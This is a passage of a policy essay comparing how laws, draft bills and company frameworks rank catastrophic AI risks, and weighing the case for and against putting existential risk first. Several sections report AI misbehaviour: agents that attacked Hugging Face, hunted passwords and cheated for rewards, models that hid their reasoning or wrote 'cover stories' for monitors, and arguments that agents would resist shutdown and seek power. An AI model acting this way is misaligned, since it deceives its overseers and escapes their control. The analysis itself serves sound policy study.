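In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. The Code therefore covers a wider range of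 risks than the American laws, and it does not use a death toll.

Its definitions are broader too. A model poses a cyber risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to cyberattacks for malicious people. Helping the gang that robs clinics would count if the attacks were sophisticated and large in scale. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is close to the UN panel's and doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Elsewhere, the Code lists irreversibility as one of several features that can make a risk systemic.

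For each of the four risks, developers define tiers of danger by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe abilities the model does not yet have. A developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error in its tests. If it isn't, the developer agrees not to proceed until it has reduced the risk, and to restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. This commitment is stronger than what either state law requires, although the developer itself still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

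The Code is voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a tool that helps developers show they are complying with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply by some other means.

### Congress and the Anthropic draft

Congress has passed no equivalent law. Its main AI safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

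A developer could challenge a suspension at a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

One definition in the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) comes closer to weighing risks than anything in SB 53. Under this definition, a developer has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A very useful model could therefore pass this test with more remaining risk than a less useful one. Applying the test requires estimating both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

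The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to start again. A rival proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

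On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, met California's threshold for casualties or damage, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

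The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

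The order of events matters as much as the standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model first and defend its decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until the government had won in court. If that took two weeks, anyone could download a copy of an open-weight model in the meantime.

Some risks are also easier to prove "imminent" than others. Investigators who find a terrorist cell using a model can point to a plan and perhaps a date. It would be much harder to prove in court that an agent is about to escape control, especially if it behaves well whenever someone is watching.

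There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a government that can suspend models on its own authority could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic's clash with the administration explains the draft. He also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But a court could protect against political abuse without a prior trial if a suspension took effect at once and lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within days.

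Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. After the leak, Anthropic called its wording on this point "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.

### Britain and China

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology ministry said the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", as London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance's speech on AI* reports. The essay presents the change as a response to Vance's speech in Paris three days earlier. Ministers gave a different reason, saying that the institute should concentrate on protecting national security and preventing crime.

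The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said that its work would not change, which suggests that those subjects had never been a large part of it. The institute kept its research on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It still studies loss of control, for example by testing whether models can copy themselves to other computers. The renaming therefore changed how Britain presents the institute more than which catastrophic risks it takes seriously.

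China's main official statement on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version covered automated cyberattacks and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that AI systems might one day acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. The framework does not rank these dangers, which appear in a long list that includes discrimination and disruption of the social order.

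The framework is guidance, while China's rules on approving models before release are law. Neither is enough on its own to show how Beijing ranks the risks. A foreign reader could easily conclude from the framework alone that Beijing puts loss of control first, or from the approval rules alone that it cares only about censorship.

### How the International AI Safety Report grades the evidence

Governments can use the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, whose latest full edition came out in February 2026, as a common scientific basis for their priorities. It separates the risks by the kind of evidence available but does not formally grade them.

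Of the three risks, the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations, though it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons came mostly from tests of models' knowledge, so the practical obstacles remained uncertain.

Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. These judgements predate Mythos Preview and the incidents of the following summer, so the part about current systems may be out of date. The order of the risks is still informative, but it reflects how much researchers know about each one. A government that read it as a ranking by danger would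 be assuming that poorly understood risks are small.

### What companies track

Frontier developers wrote their own frameworks before any law required them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It focuses on "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The number of people is dozens of times higher than in California's definition, and the dollar amount is hundreds of times higher.

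OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well. Neither rating automatically bans a release, so OpenAI could launch GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating for cyberattacks.

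The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company strengthens protection against theft of the model and reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. For some abilities, it does the same before using the model widely inside the company.

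Anthropic tracks cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control in the plan it published to comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Thresholds in its separate Responsible Scaling Policy have triggered stronger safeguards, such as those introduced with Claude Opus 4. Sarah Myers West explains in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that the policy also once committed Anthropic to stop building its models if it believed their abilities had outstripped its control over them. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

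SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, so these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. A developer can still change its own threshold if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Unlike SB 53, the White House accord has no penalties.

### Why thresholds measure abilities

None of these frameworks contains a rule such as "do not release a model with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction". Nobody could apply such a rule. If one adviser put the chance at 0.1% and another at 10%, they would reach opposite decisions, and no experiment could show in time which was right. Constantin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show which model to hold back.

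Abilities are much easier to test. Before a model is released, AISI can run it a dozen times on the same simulated network, count its successes and let others repeat the test. The result also helps in choosing safeguards, because a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities needs different ones from a model that is good at virology.

Developers can sometimes express a worry about control as an ability of this kind. One of OpenAI's markers for Critical self-improvement is a model that lets the company achieve a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. The marker measures faster progress, which could leave people less time to prevent a loss of control, but it doesn't measure the chance of that loss.

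A company may come to treat the risks it can measure as the important ones. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a version of this criticism on behalf of people AI is already harming. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's policy has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors. For example, criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, which doesn't require a model to pass a threshold for catastrophe.

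People who worry most about extinction can make the same complaint for the opposite reason. Tests of ability don't measure how a model tends to behave, and a model that detects a test may conceal those tendencies. A gradual handover of decisions to AI would also not cross any current threshold.

Khlaaf's objection is stronger against a company that presents its framework as a complete account of safety than against thresholds themselves. Other laws can deal with fraud and faulty products, and even Anthropic's draft bill would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The objection about inclinations is harder to answer, because no other body of law covers a model that passes every test and then misbehaves. Thresholds are probably still the best available trigger for safeguards, but staying below them shows only that a model lacks the abilities its testers checked for.

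| Instrument | Risks named | Threshold | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | From 1 January 2027 |
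| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Measurable capability tiers set by each developer | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | More than 50 people or over $1 billion; the risk must be imminent for a suspension | No, still a bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from control | More than 50 people or over $1 billion; the risk must be foreseeable and imminent | No, a proposal |
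| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of control; many social harms | No casualty or damage figure | No, guidance |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical abilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical capability levels | Company policy; SB 53 enforces what developers publish under it |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; undermining human control | Critical capability levels | As for OpenAI |
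| Anthropic's SB 53 plan | Cyberattacks; biological and nuclear threats; loss of control | Capability thresholds set by Anthropic | As for OpenAI |

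## What is the case for putting existential risk first?

People who put existential risk first argue that very capable AI might cause human extinction in pursuit of some other goal, and that extinction could not be undone. In autumn 2026, some of the people who build frontier models began to make this case in public, and several thought the danger was only years away.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

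Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was not enough to withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

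Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right and put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight than his percentage, which is a personal judgement, because he runs the work on alignment that the plan would come from.

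Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade was "not unreasonable", as Constantin reports. He added in the same interview that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, because people have never dealt with a technology that may soon be more intelligent than they are. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) ("'Godfather of AI' Hinton: AI disaster is getting closer"), he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it could come in 10 or fewer.

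A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown a degree of misalignment that could be catastrophic in more capable agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

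People could recover from such a catastrophe, so the essay supports slowing down more directly than it supports expecting extinction. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

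Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. They gave two technical reasons: reinforcement learning makes models better at winning rewards by cheating, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring it. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

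The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the tests they described. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Sceptics suspect that such warnings are partly advertising, since a company that calls its product a threat to humanity also makes it sound very powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slower pace, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason not to let him write the rules. But such an interest does much less to explain the warning from Coxon, who left the industry and denied that it was a marketing stunt.

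### An extinction cannot be undone

The warnings add urgency, but the argument for putting existential risk first is older and rests on three premises. The first is that extinction is worse than other disasters because it is irreversible and prevents all future generations from living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 2013 paper on preventing existential risk. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, then 10^16 people could still live (10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 100). That is more than a million times the number alive today.

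Toby Ord, another philosopher, makes a similar case in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He adds that people alive now inherited their knowledge and institutions from thousands of generations, and that extinction would end everything those generations worked for. Ord and Bostrom apply much the same reasoning to a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny.

Some philosophers think that we should make people's lives go well, but that it doesn't matter morally whether future people come into existence. On this view, the main harm of extinction is the death of everyone alive at the time. Killing 8 billion people would still be a thousand times worse than a pandemic that killed 8 million, so extinction would remain a very high priority if it were at all likely. But the view leaves out the enormous number of possible future people that Bostrom's version of the argument uses to justify work on even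 a tiny reduction in the risk.

### Power helps with almost any goal

The second premise explains how AI could cause such an outcome without anyone wanting it. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, an idea called instrumental convergence. An AI system that manages a hospital and one that designs bridges have different goals, but both can do more with extra money and computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

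In an interview quoted by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. He says a moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method, but a really smart one would realise that its users wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton does not find this fully reassuring, because a system that understands what people meant could still take control from them if that were the quickest way to get the work done.

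The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the worry into a chain of six claims about what will happen by 2070. The first two are that it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to use. The last three are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will go on until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Someone who rejects any one of these claims can reject the conclusion.

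### Protection has to come first

The third premise is that people could not correct the fault after extinction, because nobody would be left to investigate, or after a permanent loss of control, because the AI system would prevent the correction. By contrast, flying became safe largely because investigators recovered the wreckage after crashes and airlines corrected the fault on every other aircraft of that type. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), Hinton told The Guardian in October that people will not get a second chance if AI takes over.

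People can still learn from smaller failures before then. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to change how it monitors its models, and Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could hardly act or deceive, so there was not much to study. His view qualifies the premise that protection must come before the danger, since developers may only be able to build that protection once models resemble the dangerous ones.

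Supporters reply that lessons from weaker models may not carry over. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing methods would then stop working. If so, researchers may have only a short period when models are advanced enough to learn from but still weak enough to control.

### How fast the time is running out

The length of that period depends on the speed of progress, which is why supporters paid so much attention to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's model results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding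 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model is four years away and the work needed to control it takes three years. Developers have a year to spare. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the model arrives in two years and the safety work is a year late. AI can speed up safety research too, but that research would have to go at least 1.5 times as fast to finish in time. Faster progress can therefore make a distant danger urgent even if it is no harder to prevent.

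In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he expects that to go very badly. The evidence that the pace of progress has doubled is much too weak to support that conclusion. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

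Faster progress also does not mean that present models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two documents are good evidence against treating advanced AI as a concern for the distant future, but they do not establish what such AI would do.

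### Would AI systems want that much power?

Critics seldom deny that extinction is irreversible. They dispute that AI systems will seek enough power to cause it, that people will have too little warning, and that preventing it has the enormous value Bostrom and Ord give it. The most detailed attack on the power-seeking premise comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its defenders often run together:

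- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for existential risk depends on the last claim, which does not follow from the first. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who want some power want to rule the world. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept the end of human control to achieve their goals.

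People who put existential risk first often point to training that rewards the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view, learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the plants. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to find a cure sooner, it refused and explained why.

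That answer is weak evidence, because a model can state a limit and then ignore it, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Franzen (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This argument has the same problem, because intelligence may help a system understand what people value without making it care. Franzen also argues that people could use friendly AI systems to fight a hostile one. That argument is better, but it assumes that developers will have learned how to make the friendly ones reliable.

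Other defenders have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, under most ways of assigning value to the possible outcomes, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. For example, suppose an agent can end up in four states, one of which is being switched off, and cares only about which one it ends up in. There are 24 ways to rank the four from best to worst, and in 18 of them another state ranks above being switched off, so the agent would avoid shutdown.

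Thorstad responds by replacing the single switched-off state with 30 harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep, together called Dreamland. The agent can now end up in any of 33 states, and if every ranking of them is equally common, its top-ranked state is in Dreamland about 91% of the time (30 ÷ 33). By the same counting method, most agents would now choose to be harmless. But relabelling the off state doesn't make AI safe, so counting rankings is a poor guide to what a real agent will do. A real agent's goals come from training, which makes some goals far more likely than others.

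This objection defeats the theorem as a proof of danger, but training does not always support Thorstad's case. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it can favour cheating as well as honesty. The agents in those incidents sought passwords and a better score, which is still very far from seeking control over humanity. The evidence has therefore strengthened the claim that AI systems sometimes pursue power, but the claim that they would pursue catastrophic amounts of it remains unproven.

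Thorstad concludes that such great public concern needs an equally strong argument, but he does not try to show that the risk is small. Much of the disagreement is about which side must provide evidence. Thorstad wants evidence of the risk before governments shift money from problems such as poverty, while people who put existential risk first want evidence of safety before companies build systems that nobody could stop.

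### When high risk makes prevention worth less

Thorstad raised a different objection in a 2023 paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*. He showed that a very high risk of extinction can be a reason to value each reduction in that risk less, because if humanity survives this century, it may well die out in the next. People who think the risk is that high usually conclude that more should be spent on reducing it.

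In his simplest model, humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value, v. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r on average, counting this century and all later ones. That is 5 centuries' worth of value if r is 20% and 500 if r is 0.2%. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 centuries of value at the higher risk and 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 at the lower risk, a hundred times as much.

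The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Survival is then worth 1,000 centuries, and the reduction is worth one century. Many supporters believe that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and they can argue that well-aligned AI would make later centuries safer. Amodei writes that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. But a few decades of protection is not enough. The argument requires the risk to fall a long way and stay low for a very long time, which is a strong claim about centuries that nobody can observe.

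Thorstad's model is most damaging to arguments that rely on trillions of future people. People who want to prevent extinction because it would kill them, their children and everyone else alive don't need to assume anything about the distant future.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI that this case depends on. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect people to have time to notice problems and respond.

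They also think debates about superintelligence confuse ability with power. A capable system can do little harm if people limit its permissions, monitor it and keep the authority to overrule it, and they can do all this without solving alignment first. They favour policies that make society more resilient and warn that drastic measures against a speculative danger, such as confining advanced AI to a few companies, would concentrate power and could leave everyone less safe.

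Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position but largely kept it. Later in 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. In a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control, they accepted that much stronger general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future, but they still doubted that this would happen. That concession narrows the dispute to whether such systems are coming and whether ordinary controls would contain them.

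METR's finding does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since methods can improve quickly while the rest of the economy changes slowly. The incidents of 2026 are a bigger problem for their view. The agents broke into outside systems while developers were still training and testing them, so slow adoption by customers did not protect the victims. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better permissions and monitoring would have stopped those agents. The staff who spoke to Axios say that their companies already struggle to contain stronger models. But until someone publishes the tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the controls were poor or the models were too capable for even good controls to contain.

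### Estimates without a method

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, complained in September that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Huang has an interest in playing down the danger because he sells the chips that AI companies need, but his complaint is serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had made it in more detail in 2024. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory of it, so estimates rest on personal judgement.

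Nobody can check that judgement against repeated outcomes, either. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain every day for a year, it should rain on about 36 or 37 days. But Hubinger's forecast concerns one event, and survival would be compatible with an estimate of 1%, 10% or 50%. Such estimates are also loose. In September, for example, Hinton accepted 10% within a decade, while in October DoNews reported his estimate as 10% to 20% over the next few decades.

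Hinton answered Huang that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The comparison works as a warning, but engineers can test how often a car rolls over, and there is no comparable method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. The lack of a method also weakens the case of people who are sure that the risk is negligible, including Trump, who says he has no concerns about extinction. A risk well below 10% could still justify placing evaluators inside AI companies or delaying development by a few months. Supporters would need to be much more confident in their estimate to justify halting AI development altogether, or taking most of the money from work against cyberattacks and pandemics.

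## Can near-term and existential risks be compared in numbers?

One way to compare two dangers is to multiply the probability of each by the number of people it would kill. In principle, this works for both an epidemic and human extinction. But the result depends on several numbers that researchers can only guess, and reasonable guesses can rank either danger as the greater one.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

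*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) compares 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misaligned AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

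Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

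| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Companies or states racing to release AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, no risk fell below 5%, and five still had a chance above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

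These estimates are high, and may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each expert rated the subjects they work on. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The effect of the measures is even less certain, because the survey did not specify them, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

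### One word for very different disasters

The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that kills nobody but causes more than $100 billion in losses is therefore in the same category as human extinction. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't show how much of that probability the experts gave to either.

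Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions in the next five years". Some of the experts behind this figure may have been thinking of millions of deaths, but others may have been thinking of financial losses, which are easier to estimate.

The two numerical thresholds are also far from equivalent. Dividing $100 billion by one million deaths gives $100,000 per death, much less than governments usually spend to save a life. Another survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Those thresholds imply $2 billion per death, much more than governments usually spend. The survey was published in mid-2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate.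 The thresholds in each survey determine which disasters count, though neither group meant them as a price for a life.

The institute's survey is more useful for comparing risks because experts also gave separate estimates for a much larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. The median for the larger disaster was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The chances of it happening by 2030 were put at 0.08% and 1%, respectively.

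The smaller event is thus 12 to 62 times as likely, but the larger one would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people, which is more than 16 million times as many as 50. The larger event therefore has far more expected deaths, unless the smaller one usually kills far more than 50 people. The larger event isn't necessarily existential, since more than 7 billion people would survive it.

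The Delphi probabilities can't be added up to get the total risk from AI. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would add up to 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9^18), but 10% if they always happened together.

The true figure probably lies between these, because many of the risks overlap or share causes. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits the first two rows in the table, and a race between companies could make that outcome more likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

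### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

An epidemic is easier to compare with extinction because both have a death toll. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

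The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to get round safeguards, and if major economies made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The study's abstract includes the 1.5% and 0.4% figures but not 1.25%, so someone who reads only the abstract could slightly overestimate the reduction the experts expected from these measures.

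Parry and colleagues, who asked forecasters about the large laboratory trial, also asked them to estimate the risk of an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

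### The same number of lives

If safeguards cut the annual chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people from 1.5% to 0.4%, they would save an average of (0.015 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 1,100 lives a year. If the starting chance were 1.25%, the figure the experts started from, they would save 850.

About 8.2 billion people are alive. A measure that reduces the annual risk of extinction by 1,100 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1.3 in 10 million, would therefore save the same number of lives on average. If the two measures cost the same, this calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

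Such a reduction is easier to achieve if the risk is large to begin with. Some researchers at frontier companies put the risk of extinction at around 10% within a decade, or roughly 1% a year. If they are right, a measure needs to remove only about one part in 75,000 of the risk to match the epidemic safeguards. If the risk is one in a million a year, the measure would have to remove 13% of it. People who accept the same calculation can therefore disagree about which measure to fund because their estimates of the risk differ.

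### What changes the ranking

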